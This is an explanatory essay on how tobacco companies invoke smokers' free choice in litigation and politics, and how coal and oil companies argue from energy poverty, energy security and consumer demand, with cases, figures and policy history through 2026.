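The largest set of recent verdicts comes from Florida and stems from a class action named after Howard Engle, a paediatrician who smoked. In 1999 a jury found that cigarettes were addictive, that they caused 20 diseases and that the companies had committed fraud. It later set punitive damages at about $145 billion for the whole class. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out that award and broke up the class, but allowed former members to sue individually and to rely on the first jury's findings about the companies.

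The argument about individual choice helped the industry here without a jury having to accept it. A single trial cannot resolve hundreds of thousands of claims if what each smoker knew and did must be judged separately. A federal appeals court had raised similar concerns in 1996, when it rejected *Castano*, a proposed nationwide class of addicted smokers. Rabin estimates that the class could have covered about 40 million claims, when only about 100 individual suits were under way.

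Risi and Proctor put the number of potential claims in Florida at 800,000. About 8,000 people sued, and courts had tried only about 250 of the cases by 2019. HHS counted 71 verdicts for plaintiffs and 34 for the companies from 2009 to 2013, which means plaintiffs won 68 percent. Daynard later estimated their success rate at two-thirds, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*.

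That rate is weaker evidence about the choice argument than it seems, because Florida plaintiffs start with negligence and conspiracy already established and their lawyers presumably try the stronger cases first. According to a 2012 abstract from the National Conference on Tobacco or Health, however, companies were using the plaintiffs' need to prove addiction to argue personal responsibility.

Jurors who find for a smoker can still assign him part of the fault. Florida's rule for these cases is pure comparative fault, which reduces the damages but never bars them. The table applies the different rules to a hypothetical award of $10 million in compensatory damages only, first with the smoker 40 percent at fault and then with 80 percent, as in Cipollone.

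| Rule | Smoker 40 percent at fault | Smoker 80 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Modified comparative fault, as in New Jersey | $6 million | Nothing |
| Pure comparative fault, as in Florida | $6 million | $2 million |
| Florida, where the jury also finds intentional wrongdoing such as fraud | $10 million | $10 million |

The last row reflects *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds*, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 2017. The jury had awarded $10.5 million in compensation but put 25 percent of the fault on the smoker, James Schoeff, so the trial judge cut the award to $7.875 million. Florida's fault-sharing law made an exception for intentional wrongs. The company argued that the exception did not apply because a smoker's suit was essentially about a defective product and careless conduct. The supreme court restored the full amount because the jury had also found intentional wrongdoing. Since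 this ruling, a cigarette maker sued in Florida can persuade jurors that the smoker was partly to blame and still owe full compensation if they also find that it deceived him.

Even so, the sums paid are small beside the original $145 billion award. By March 2025, Philip Morris USA had paid about $452 million in Florida judgments and related costs, plus about $62 million in interest. New verdicts vary widely. King & Spalding (2026), counsel for R.J. Reynolds, reported in January that the jury in a retrial over Dawn Schlefstein's lung disease awarded $675,000 and no punitive damages, after the first jury had awarded about $42 million. *Florida Jury Returns Defense Verdict In Sickly Smoker's Defect Design Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a Miami jury in February found Philip Morris's cigarettes defective but decided that they had not caused the plaintiff's illnesses.

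Cigarette makers still use the choice argument outside the *Engle* cases. CourtroomCast's *Petruzziello, et al. v. Philip Morris, et al* (2025) describes a November 2025 trial in which they argued that a woman who died of lung cancer had kept smoking despite knowing the dangers and had not tried hard enough to quit. The jury found for her family, but CourtroomCast puts the damages at only $510,000. A year earlier, a Hawaii jury had returned a $91 million verdict against R.J. Reynolds. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court refused Philip Morris a new trial in a case where the jury had awarded $1 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge had already cut that to about $56 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Philip Morris Must Pay $56 Million in Wrongful Death Suit* (2026).

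According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever sued. To make Philip Morris face the full cost of its conduct, the jurors multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and set punitive damages at $28 billion. The judge cut this to $28 million. Some who never sued no doubt blamed themselves, as the choice argument encouraged them to, but many others must have lacked the money, proof or time.

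### The people in the next seat

In politics, the choice argument weakened once the dispute included people who had not chosen to smoke. Rabin writes that in the 1960s most people regarded other people's smoke as an annoyance at worst. The smoker's freedom to light up carried about as much weight as the nonsmoker's freedom to breathe clean air. From the mid-1970s, nonsmokers' groups began to argue that the smoke damaged their health. They had little data at first, but in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes cancer, and an Environmental Protection Agency report followed.

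Evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful changed what freedom of choice implied. A liberal who would let an adult risk his own lungs does not have the same reason to let him risk a waitress's. It was also not clear that the waitress had agreed to the risk by taking the job, since many people have few jobs to choose from. Supporters of smoking bans could therefore accept everything the companies said about adult freedom and still favor a ban. The companies responded by trying to discredit the evidence, which returned them to the kind of factual dispute that the choice argument had let them avoid.

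Flight attendants made the same point in court. A class of about 60,000 nonsmokers who had breathed smoke at work sued the companies for concealing the danger, and the companies settled during the trial in 1997. According to HHS, they agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights to and from the United States and to pay $300 million for a research foundation. The attendants' lawyers received another $49 million.

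Smoke-free laws came mostly from state and local governments. Rabin counts 18 states and 342 municipalities that had banned smoking in restaurants by 2006, and 44 states that had restricted it in workplaces by 2005. He credits small, close-knit local groups for the spread of these laws. The industry's donations to key members of Congress gave it little influence over hundreds of separate town councils.

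The tobacco industry's money could still sway local governments. The council of Puyallup, Washington, repealed a smoke-free restaurant rule rather than pay to defend it against a lawsuit that R.J. Reynolds financed, even though the legal case looked weak. But in California in 1994, the industry spent $18.9 million, about 18 times what its opponents spent, on Proposition 188, which would have replaced local smoking laws with a weaker state standard. The measure won less than 30 percent of the vote.

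In 2001, a court in the Australian state of New South Wales awarded damages to a nonsmoking bar worker who had developed throat cancer. People interviewed for *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke* said that fear of such lawsuits had led pubs and clubs to ban smoking voluntarily, though one campaigner was disappointed by how little the 2001 case had achieved.

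Smoke-free workplaces also reduced the share of people who smoked by 3.8 to 6 percent, according to studies that Rabin cites, and he attributes much of this to the nuisance of going outside. Campaigners did not have to defend paternalism to win laws that helped smokers quit. Rabin expected them to fail if they tried to regulate smoking in private homes, although children and partners there are among the people most exposed. A smoker's claim to be left alone is much stronger at home, and enforcement there would be intrusive.

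### Taxes, flavours and birth years

The choice argument is strongest against measures aimed at smokers themselves. Rabin, who generally supports tobacco control, was troubled by high cigarette taxes for this reason. A high enough tax comes close to a ban, and it falls mostly on poorer people, among whom smoking is increasingly concentrated. He contrasted such taxes with public information and smoke-free laws, which largely avoid the charge of paternalism.

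The freedom-of-choice argument did not stop states from raising cigarette taxes. In 2002, 21 states raised them, and within a year the average state tax doubled from 31 to 62 cents a pack. Rabin attributes much of the increase to states' need for revenue. A state short of money may raise the tax even if many people object to it on principle. Most studies Rabin cites find that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette purchases by about 3 to 5 percent, so the state collects more money while some people smoke less. Indiana added $2 a pack in July 2025, and Maine added $1.50 in January 2026.

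Smokers have also become a smaller part of the electorate, so fewer voters have a personal stake in opposing new cigarette taxes. Rabin reports that 42.4 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and just under 21 percent in 2005.

Flavour bans are harder to oppose on grounds of adult choice, because flavours also attract teenagers. About 63 percent of California voters upheld a state ban on most flavoured tobacco in 2022. The industry has done better at the federal level. The Biden administration delayed a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes amid lobbying and concern about how police would treat Black smokers, many of whom prefer menthol, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Adult choice was one of several objections, and it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

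The sharpest objection is to generational sales bans, which forbid sales to anyone born after a certain date, so the legal age effectively rises every year. New Zealand passed one in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. Britain's House of Commons passed a similar bill in March 2025, covering people born from 2009 onwards, and the Maldives began enforcing a ban in November 2025 for those born from 2007. Kemi Badenoch, then a British minister, objected to an earlier version of the British bill because it would give adults born a day apart permanently different rights to buy cigarettes.

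Supporters can answer that the younger woman has probably never smoked, so the law does not take away a habit and may keep her from becoming addicted, and that it restricts sellers without punishing smokers. But neither point explains why a well-informed forty-year-old should need protection from a purchase that her slightly older friend is allowed to make.

South Africa stopped all tobacco sales during its 2020 lockdown, and a trade group of local manufacturers sued, calling the ban irrational. The group lost its case and its first attempt to appeal, according to *Are they trying to control us people?*, a study of news coverage. British American Tobacco's South African subsidiary won a separate challenge in December 2020, months after sales had resumed.

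In disputes over milder rules, courts have usually sided with governments. *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined 96 judgments on tobacco control measures in different countries. Governments won outright in 36 of the 45 that cited the convention, a global treaty on tobacco control, and in 34 of the 51 that did not. Courts decided these cases on many legal questions besides personal liberty, and some of the laws survived only after years of litigation. Where a rule was on hold during that time, companies could keep selling under the old rules.

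## How do coal and oil companies argue from energy poverty?

Energy poverty is the lack of affordable, reliable electricity and clean cooking fuel. Many coal and oil companies answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that the world's poor need their products, which would make it reckless to cut off the supply.

Peabody Energy, then the world's largest private-sector coal company, made this case in a campaign called Advanced Energy for Life, launched in February 2014. World Coal's *Peabody launches energy campaign*, adapted from the company's press release, lists the campaign's aims as ending energy poverty, winning support for low-cost power, and promoting technology that cuts power plant emissions. Peabody's chief executive, Gregory Boyce, said that 3.5 billion people lacked adequate energy and that more than 4 million died each year as a result. He said the greatest crisis was "not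 an environmental crisis predicted by computer models" but a human one that people had the power to solve.

Boyce described poverty, rather than warming, as the problem, blamed people who wanted to "make energy scarce and expensive", and offered more coal as the remedy. In its advertisements, Peabody called energy poverty "the world's number one human and environmental crisis".

But the campaign's practical demands mostly concerned rich countries. Peabody wanted the United States to protect existing coal plants from "regulatory overreach" and Australia to abolish its carbon tax and scale back its renewable energy targets. In *Peabody Energy moves against "global energy poverty"*, a company spokesman told Davidson that the greatest success would be to change the global conversation.

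Peabody had help from Burson-Marsteller, the world's largest public relations firm, which confirmed its role to HuffPost. In the 1990s the firm helped form the National Smokers Alliance, a "smoker's rights" group funded by the tobacco industry. Burson-Marsteller said it stopped working for tobacco clients in 2010.

MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, called the campaign by far the coal industry's best since the 1990s. Peabody also lobbied leaders at the G20 summit in Brisbane in late 2014, where Boyce claimed half a million supporters on social media. Grist, an environmental news site, suspected that Peabody had bought many of them. Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, was already making a similar case. Eco-Business' *Research spanner thrown into coal’s publicity machine* quotes him as saying that "coal is good for humanity."

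### What Peabody did about it

In *All talk, no action*, a brief for the Australia Institute think tank, Campbell, Amos and Scarlett (2014) examined what coal companies had done to give poor people electricity. They read company reports and contacted the firms and three Australian mining lobbies. Peabody had given nearly $5 million to charity in 2013, or 0.07 percent of its revenue, but they found no money, staff time or discounted fuel for any project that directly relieved energy poverty.

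Some of its competitors had done more. Adani provided solar street lights in rural India, BHP Billiton supported solar projects in Pakistan, and the Thai company Banpu built a diesel-powered village grid in Indonesia. Campbell and his co-authors found no coal company that had supported a coal-powered project for people without electricity.

Peabody's inaction casts doubt on its sincerity, but the other companies' choices are better evidence of whether its argument was sound. Campbell and colleagues conclude that coal made no economic sense for these projects, because a coal plant needs expensive infrastructure before it can supply a single home. A defender could fairly reply that coal plants are meant for cities and factories, not small charity projects, but would then be conceding that coal is a poor way to reach remote villages, where many people without electricity live.

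### A crisis as a matter of opinion

The conservation group WWF complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) about one of Peabody's British newspaper advertisements, and the ASA ruled on three points in August 2014. It rejected the complaint about the "number one" crisis because readers would recognise the phrase as Peabody's opinion, which needed no proof. It also rejected the complaint that Peabody misleadingly presented itself as working to solve energy poverty, because the advertisement had not claimed that coal was the only solution and some people believed that cheap fossil fuels should come first and cleaner energy later.

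The ASA upheld WWF's complaint about the term "clean coal". It found that readers were likely to take "clean" to mean that the process produced no carbon dioxide or other emissions, which was false, and barred the advertisement in its existing form. Peabody Energy's *UK Advertising Standards Authority Decision Supports Open Discussion Of Coal's Vital Role* (2014) nevertheless presented the ruling as a victory and described the adverse finding as a call for "greater clarification". Shankleman's *Peabody Energy vows to continue with revamped 'clean coal' ad* reports that the company said it would keep running the advertisement with a footnote.

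The ASA could test whether coal is clean, but it had no obvious way to test Peabody's moral argument that poverty matters more than climate change. In its defence, Peabody also cited a report saying that extra carbon dioxide had helped crops grow and that the observed effects of climate change differed from the predictions.

### From an advertisement to the US cabinet

Oil companies used the same reasoning. At ExxonMobil's 2013 shareholder meeting, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, asked what good it was to save the planet if humanity suffers. The writer Alex Epstein developed the idea into a general argument in *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014). He argues that we should judge energy by whether it helps people flourish, and that cheap, reliable fuel has helped enormously, partly by giving them the means to protect themselves from storms, drought and cold.

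Epstein's argument applies to a commuter in Texas as well as a villager in Malawi, so it defends far more fossil fuel use than an appeal to energy poverty can. But it tends to credit fossil fuels with all the benefits of energy. If a solar panel and a battery can run the same refrigerator, coal's only benefit is whatever money or trouble it saves, and its extra pollution counts against that.

Chris Wright took the argument into government when he became US energy secretary in February 2025. As head of Liberty Energy, an American fracking company, he had published *Bettering Human Lives*, a report that ranked ending energy poverty above reaching net zero emissions. An Axios item reposted in prorevnews' *Global electricity* (2025) describes lack of access to electricity as one of his chief concerns. In March 2025 he told a summit on African power in Washington that Western governments had been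 wrong to discourage Africans from developing coal. Yet the administration he served had just cut most of Power Africa, the main American programme for bringing electricity to the continent.

### Does energy lift people out of poverty?

The argument depends on three premises: that energy lifts people out of poverty, that fossil fuels are the cheapest way to supply it, and that restricting producers in rich countries deprives the poor of it.

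The evidence that more electricity improves lives is good, at least for people who have very little energy. Without electricity, children study by kerosene lamp and clinics struggle to keep vaccines cold. Campbell and colleagues, who reject most of Peabody's claims, accept that more electricity improves lives where people use very little of it. Beyond basic access, they find little correlation between electricity use and human development. Mexico, Brazil and China scored about the same on the United Nations' index of human development, although China used the most electricity per person and Mexico the least.

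The need is also large. An annual progress report by five international bodies estimates that 655 million people had no electricity in 2024 and two billion cooked with polluting fuels (World Bank, 2026). *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments and counts differently, puts the number without electricity in 2025 at 720 million. Population growth offsets much of the progress. SEforALL's *Universal Energy Access* reports that Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but the number without power has fallen by only 10 million.

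Peabody reached its figure of 3.5 billion by counting everyone whose access to energy it considered inadequate. The usual counts at the time were much lower, at 1.3 billion people without electricity and 2.6 billion without clean cooking facilities. The 4 million deaths that Peabody cited came from smoke in homes where people burned wood, dung or coal, so a new power station would prevent them only if those families got a connection and could afford to cook with electricity.

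### Are fossil fuels the cheapest way to supply it?

Whether grid electricity is the cheaper option depends on where people live and what they need the power for. According to Grist's account of the costs in 2014, it was cheaper until a household was more than a kilometre or two from the existing network, after which the cost of new lines wiped out the saving. Most people without electricity in sub-Saharan Africa live in the countryside. The World Bank describes off-grid solar and mini-grids, small networks that serve a village or two, as cost-effective ways to reach them. It also points out that many households near a power line cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring, costs that cheap coal does not reduce.

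Solar power has grown quickly since Peabody's campaign. It met over a quarter of the growth in global energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Africa imported about 26 gigawatts of solar equipment that year, far more than the new installations in its official records.

But the spread of solar panels can make it seem that poor people are getting more energy than they are. *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (Mail & Guardian, 2026), which covers the IEA's latest outlook, reports that most small household systems can power little more than lights and a phone charger. Much of the expected growth in solar will serve people who already have electricity, and critics say the same of large coal plants. By 2035 solar could make up almost 40 percent of Africa's generating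 capacity but supply less than 20 percent of its electricity, because panels produce nothing at night.

Grids still matter, since grid extensions and mini-grids made up almost 90 percent of new connections in 2024, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. But a grid can carry power from coal, gas, dams or solar farms, so the need for grids is not in itself an argument for fossil fuels. The premise was more plausible for coal in 2014 than it is now, but it remains plausible for gas in places that have their own gas supply and need power after dark.

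### Who buys the fuel?

The third premise is the weakest, at least as Peabody used it. An American rule that closes a coal plant in Ohio doesn't reduce the supply of coal to Africa. It might make coal slightly cheaper outside the United States by reducing American demand. A limit on mining or exports, however, could raise prices for importers such as India, and a lender's refusal to finance a power station in a poor country directly affects people there. Peabody blurred these differences when it invoked the poor, and the rules it most wanted to remove were in the United States and Australia.

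Most of the fuel goes to people who already have electricity. China burns more than half the world's coal, while sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa burns very little. Even African oil and gas is often exported. Energy investment on the continent should reach about $110 billion in 2026, according to Mail & Guardian, but too much of it goes into producing and exporting fossil fuels rather than into domestic power. PressAfrik's *Électricité, cuisson propre et panneaux solaires* reports an IEA estimate that closing sub-Saharan Africa's gaps in access would cost about $24 billion a year for electricity and $4 billion for clean cooking.

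Living near a coal mine doesn't guarantee electricity either. Peabody mined coal on Navajo Nation land in the American Southwest, and most of the electricity from it went to growing cities elsewhere. About 15,000 Navajo homes had no electricity, according to Grist.

### The emissions from basic access

A rough calculation shows that the poor could meet basic needs with fossil fuels without much effect on the climate, though critics of the argument sometimes imply otherwise. If all 720 million people without electricity received 500 kilowatt-hours each a year, they would use 360 billion kilowatt-hours, or 360 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world generated 32,402 TWh in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so this would add about 1.1 percent.

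If all of it came from coal, which emits about 0.9 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, emissions would be 324 million tonnes a year. The IEA put the world's energy-related emissions at 37.8 billion tonnes in 2024, so coal power for everyone now without electricity would add about 0.9 percent, or 0.8 percent using the World Bank's count of 655 million people. If a quarter of the power were lost on the way to the customer, as Grist reported of India's grid in 2014, the 0.9 percent would rise to about 1.1 percent.

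The table also shows the calculation for gas, assuming about 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh and excluding methane leaks, and for coal if each person used 7,000 kWh a year, which is closer to what people use in rich countries.

| Supply for 720 million people | Electricity | Added CO2 a year | Share of 2024 energy emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kWh each, all from coal | 360 TWh | 324 million tonnes | 0.9 percent |
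| 500 kWh each, all from gas | 360 TWh | 144 million tonnes | 0.4 percent |
| 7,000 kWh each, all from coal | 5,040 TWh | 4,536 million tonnes | 12 percent |

A share near 1 percent strongly supports the poor's claim to basic access. If coal really were the only way to give a family lights, a fan and a refrigerator, it would be hard to tell them to wait for the sake of the climate, especially when richer people cause nearly all the emissions. But that claim does not justify the other 99 percent, much of which comes from selling fuel to people who can afford alternatives. It also does not justify relying on coal to reach full prosperity, which would add a great deal of carbon, as the last row shows.

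### The African case for gas

The argument is strongest when African governments make it. Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, objected in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs* to rich countries' plans to stop financing gas projects in poor ones. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, made similar complaints that year, and the development economist Vijaya Ramachandran has argued against blanket bans on fossil fuel finance. Their main point is fairness. Africans have contributed little to climate change, and the countries that would deny them loans became rich by burning coal, oil and gas and still do so. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's chancellor went to Senegal to discuss buying its gas, although Germany had pledged the year before to stop most public finance for fossil fuel projects abroad.

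There are also practical reasons to use gas. It is already Africa's largest source of electricity, and in North Africa it helps balance the growth in solar power. Factories and fertiliser plants need steady heat and power that a village solar system cannot supply. The case is even stronger for cooking, because liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), though a fossil fuel, produces far less harmful smoke than wood or charcoal. Household air pollution still causes about 3 million deaths a year. The IEA's path to universal access gives LPG a leading role in clean cooking, according to Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025*.

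Opponents of gas finance reply that much of the money would not go to the poor. Much of the gas investment in Mozambique and Senegal, for example, is for export projects. Governments could spend any revenue from these on electricity, but nothing obliges them to. Countries that import gas are also exposed to price rises. During the 2026 disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, LPG prices rose by as much as 100 percent in some importing markets, which could push families back to cooking with wood. A gas plant built today may also become a burden on its owners if solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper.

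However, a lender that refuses to fund gas without offering cheap loans for alternatives may leave a country with diesel generators instead of solar farms. High interest rates in much of Africa add most to the cost of solar, because nearly all the spending comes at the start. It seems better to judge each project by who will receive the energy and what they would otherwise use. LPG for cooking would often pass that test, as would some gas plants that serve local customers. Export terminals and new coal plants would be much harder to justify.

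None of this supports Peabody's case much. In 2015, the Energy & Policy Institute's *Peabody’s Energy Poverty Campaign Versus Reality at Powering Africa Summit* reported interviews with African ministers and investors, all but one of whom saw no role for the company's coal in Africa. The institute campaigns against fossil fuel companies and did not take a representative sample, but the interviewees' views matter because Peabody was claiming to speak for their countries.

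### What did the argument achieve?

When Peabody launched its campaign, lenders were already restricting finance for coal plants. In 2013 the World Bank limited its support for new coal plants to rare circumstances, and President Obama restricted most coal plant finance by two US agencies, the Export-Import Bank and the Overseas Private Investment Corporation. In 2014 Peabody's campaign emailed congressional offices to argue that people's basic needs went unmet without coal. The email did not mention that Peabody was behind the campaign, according to a Friends of the Earth article on HuffPost. Two coal-state politicians tried to weaken the US limits that year, but the Senate left one proposal out of its spending bill and the other was dropped from a draft bill.

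Lenders then tightened their rules on oil and gas. The World Bank stopped financing oil and gas extraction after 2019, though it could make exceptions for gas in the poorest countries and still support some gas power plants. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, more than 30 countries pledged to end most public finance for fossil fuel projects abroad.

Lenders have since loosened some of these restrictions. In March 2025 the US Export-Import Bank approved a $4.7 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique that will mostly serve foreign buyers. In June 2025 the World Bank's board lifted its ban on funding nuclear power but could not agree on whether to fund gas extraction. The energy poverty argument probably helped keep gas on the agenda, because borrowing governments as well as companies made it. But the new American administration favoured fossil fuels and would have pushed in the same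 direction anyway.

Policy changes in Australia and the United States are just as hard to credit to Peabody's campaign. Australia repealed its carbon tax in July 2014, five months after the campaign's launch, but Abbott had won an election the year before on a promise to repeal it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency finished its Clean Power Plan to cut emissions from power plants in August 2015, despite the industry's objections. The Supreme Court suspended the plan six months later in a dispute over the agency's legal powers that had little to do with energy poverty.

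The campaign did not protect Peabody from falling coal prices. The company lost $286 million in 2013 and $749 million in 2014. In mid-2015 it reported a quarterly loss of $1 billion and its shares fell below $1, according to *Lying by Emission*, a Sierra Club article (Fatehi, 2015). It filed for bankruptcy in April 2016 and emerged a year later. In 2022 it earned about $1.3 billion, after the war in Ukraine had sharply raised coal prices and made fuel harder for poor countries to afford.

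## How do security, consumer demand and foreign rivals serve the defence of fossil fuels?

The war that restored Peabody's profits also strengthened another defence of fossil fuels, energy security, which is aimed at people in rich countries who already have electricity. Energy security means a reliable supply at an affordable price, including independence from hostile suppliers. A company that appeals to it makes restricting production look reckless by arguing that a country which limits its own oil, gas or coal will pay more for energy and may become dangerously dependent on a foreign government.

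### Gas after the invasion of Ukraine

This argument was at its strongest in 2022. Russia had supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports the year before, and after invading Ukraine in February it cut off one European customer after another. Europe could not build enough wind farms to replace that gas before winter, but it could buy liquefied natural gas (LNG) shipped by tanker from countries such as the United States.

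The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, a little-known lobby group called LNG Allies wrote to President Biden with five requests, all of which would have helped the LNG industry, according to the campaign group Global Witness. Other industry groups then made some of the same demands in public. SEJ's *Oil Industry Stirs Blowback After Weaving War Into U.S. Lobbying* describes executives and their allies in Congress citing the war when pushing for pipeline approvals, more gas exports and more drilling rights. The White House answered that companies weren't making full use of the permits they already had.

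In *The US Oil/Gas Industry and the War in Ukraine*, InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, found that during the first month of the war the industry blamed Biden's climate policies for high petrol prices, promised that more American drilling would lower them, and promoted LNG as clean. InfluenceMap considered many of these claims misleading and noted that the industry had wanted the same policies for years.

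But a war can make an old request more urgent, so the request's age proves little. A bigger problem for the industry's case is that new wells and export terminals take years to build, so projects approved in March 2022 could not have helped heat German homes that winter. Producing oil at home also does not protect drivers from world prices. The United States was already the world's largest oil producer, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, yet its drivers paid more when the price of a barrel rose to about $100.

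Governments granted some of what the industry wanted. In March 2022 Biden and the European Commission set up a joint task force on energy security. The United States promised to help find at least 15 billion cubic metres of extra LNG for Europe that year, and the Commission promised to work towards demand for about 50 billion a year until at least 2030. Three big American exporters, Cheniere, Freeport and Sempra, took part in the task force, according to Global Witness (2022). Cheniere's cash earnings rose by $3.8 billion in the first half of 2022 compared with a year earlier, and Sempra's revenue from LNG sales to Europe rose from $250 million to $1.7 billion between the start of the war and the end of July. These companies gained from the policy, but their gains don't show that they caused it, since high prices would have enriched them without any lobbying.

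The political effect on exports was temporary. Biden paused approvals of new LNG export projects in January 2024, partly because of their effect on the climate. President Trump ended the pause a year later, on his first day back in office.

Europe also used less gas. EU governments agreed to aim for a 15 percent cut between August 2022 and March 2023, and consumption fell by almost 18 percent compared with the average of recent years. A mild winter helped, but some of the saving came from factories that cut production because they could not afford the gas. In 2022, wind and solar together generated more of the EU's electricity than gas did for the first time. Germany meanwhile brought coal plants back into service and opened its first LNG terminal that December.

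European gas companies presented gas as the way to secure energy supplies. DeSmog's *Europe’s Gas Lobby Exploits Energy Security Fears in Year Since Ukraine War* analysed the social media accounts of four industry groups and found that they began posting this message much more often soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and continued to do so for the rest of the year.

Gas helped Europe through an emergency, but the security argument favours fossil fuels less clearly in the long run than the industry suggests. By 2024 the United States supplied about 45 percent of the EU's LNG, so Europe still depended on a foreign supplier, though a friendlier one. Solar panels also create dependence, since most come from China. But if China stopped selling them, the panels already on European roofs would keep working, whereas a gas plant needs new fuel every day.

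### The emergency orders of 2025

Trump turned the security argument into policy on January 20, 2025, when he declared a national energy emergency. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) describes American energy production, transport, refining and generation as "far too inadequate to meet our Nation's needs". E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* reports that the order based the emergency partly on the needs of a booming technology industry. The order refers to the next generation of technology but does not name artificial intelligence.

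The order on coal that Trump signed on April 8 described coal as critical to meeting rising electricity demand from new factories and AI data centres. It directed three cabinet secretaries to identify regions where coal power could supply such centres. A second order that day, on grid reliability, also cited AI data centres as a cause of rising demand.

The coal industry borrowed part of its defence from the AI industry. For years American electricity demand had barely grown, and coal plants were closing because gas and renewables were cheaper. Data centres gave coal a new customer that many politicians considered vital to national strength. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

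But a shortage of electricity is a reason to want more from any source that can deliver it in time. Van Ness Feldman's *Executive Order* (2025), a law firm's summary of the January order, notes that the order's definition of "energy" leaves out solar and wind. At the start of 2025, developers expected solar panels and batteries to make up about four-fifths of the generating capacity they would add that year. An administration worried mainly about running short would hardly have excluded the sources that companies were building fastest. Solar power stops at night and wind is irregular, which could justify paying extra for plants that run on demand, but batteries and gas plants can also supply power at those times.

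The orders led the Department of Energy to forbid the closure of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan in May 2025, days before its owner planned to shut it. The department has renewed the ban repeatedly. In California, federal regulators used the emergency to approve the restart of two oil pipelines owned by Sable Offshore. The pipelines had been shut since 2015, when a corroded section ruptured and spilled more than 120,000 gallons of crude near Santa Barbara. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Continues to Protect California’s Environment and Public Health*, regulators also waived a safety rule on corrosion. The state is a party to the dispute, since it is suing to stop the pipelines, but the waiver shows that an appeal to emergency can override even a rule meant to prevent the kind of failure that caused the 2015 spill.

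### The customers who burn the fuel

Oil companies can also answer the charge of recklessness by pointing to their customers. They sell fuel because people want to drive, fly and heat their homes, and between 80 and 90 percent of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it rather than producing it. On this view, a company that meets demand is no more to blame for warming than the people who create the demand.

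In 2021 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, published a study in *One Earth* of how ExxonMobil had used this idea. They assembled 180 of the company's documents on climate change, including internal memos, scientific papers and advertisements written in the style of newspaper editorials. They used software to compare how often particular words and topics appeared in each type of document, much as Risi and Proctor compared the two sides' speeches in tobacco trials. They also read the advertisements to see whom each one presented as responsible and what solution it offered.

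In the early 2000s ExxonMobil moved from outright attacks on climate science to subtler language, according to Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*. Worland (2021), writing in *Time*, reports that since the mid-2000s the company's public messages had consistently emphasised "consumers", "energy demand" and people's "needs". Advertisements gave readers tips, such as how to improve their gas mileage, and one in 2008 recommended more efficient cars as a way to reduce emissions.

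The company also began to describe climate change as a "risk". The word appeared 46 times from 2000 onwards, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA, and no term was more closely associated with climate change in the company's public statements. A risk may never happen, so a company can acknowledge one without admitting that its products are already doing harm. The first American cigarette warning was similarly hedged with the word "may".

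Supran and Oreskes likened ExxonMobil's emphasis on consumer demand to the tobacco industry's habit of blaming smokers. Supran told CNN that talk of demand misled people into thinking there was no alternative to oil. Axios' *Study finds Exxon's subtle PR shifts aim to sway public* (2021) reports their finding that the company's messages portrayed the fossil fuel economy as inevitable and driven by consumers. ExxonMobil dismissed the research as part of a litigation strategy. The word counts show what the company emphasised, but not whether readers believed it or whether the point about demand is false.

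The comparison with tobacco is also incomplete, because an oil company cannot claim that flood victims accepted the danger. Instead, it points to drivers' choices to spread the blame among millions of other people. That argument is partly right, since someone who takes a flight she doesn't need bears some responsibility for its emissions, and a rich country that heats its houses inefficiently cannot blame Exxon for all of the waste.

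Even if consumers share the blame, fossil fuel companies still bear some of it. Demand depends on what people know and what alternatives they have, so a company that misleads the public about the danger of its product, or lobbies against efficiency rules, helps to keep demand high. The company might reply that if it stopped selling oil, a competitor would sell it instead. Competitors would replace some of the oil, but any shortfall would raise the price, and people would burn somewhat less.

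### Judge Alsup's question

In 2017 San Francisco and Oakland sued five of the world's largest oil companies to make them pay for seawalls and other protection against rising seas. The cities claimed that selling fossil fuels was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. A court decides whether deliberate conduct is unreasonable by weighing its harm against its usefulness.

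Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held a public tutorial on climate science before he ruled. In his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaints* (2018), he accepted the science, as did both sides, but observed that oil and coal had powered the industrial revolution and that everyone had benefited. He asked whether it would be fair to "place the blame for global warming on those who supplied what we demanded".

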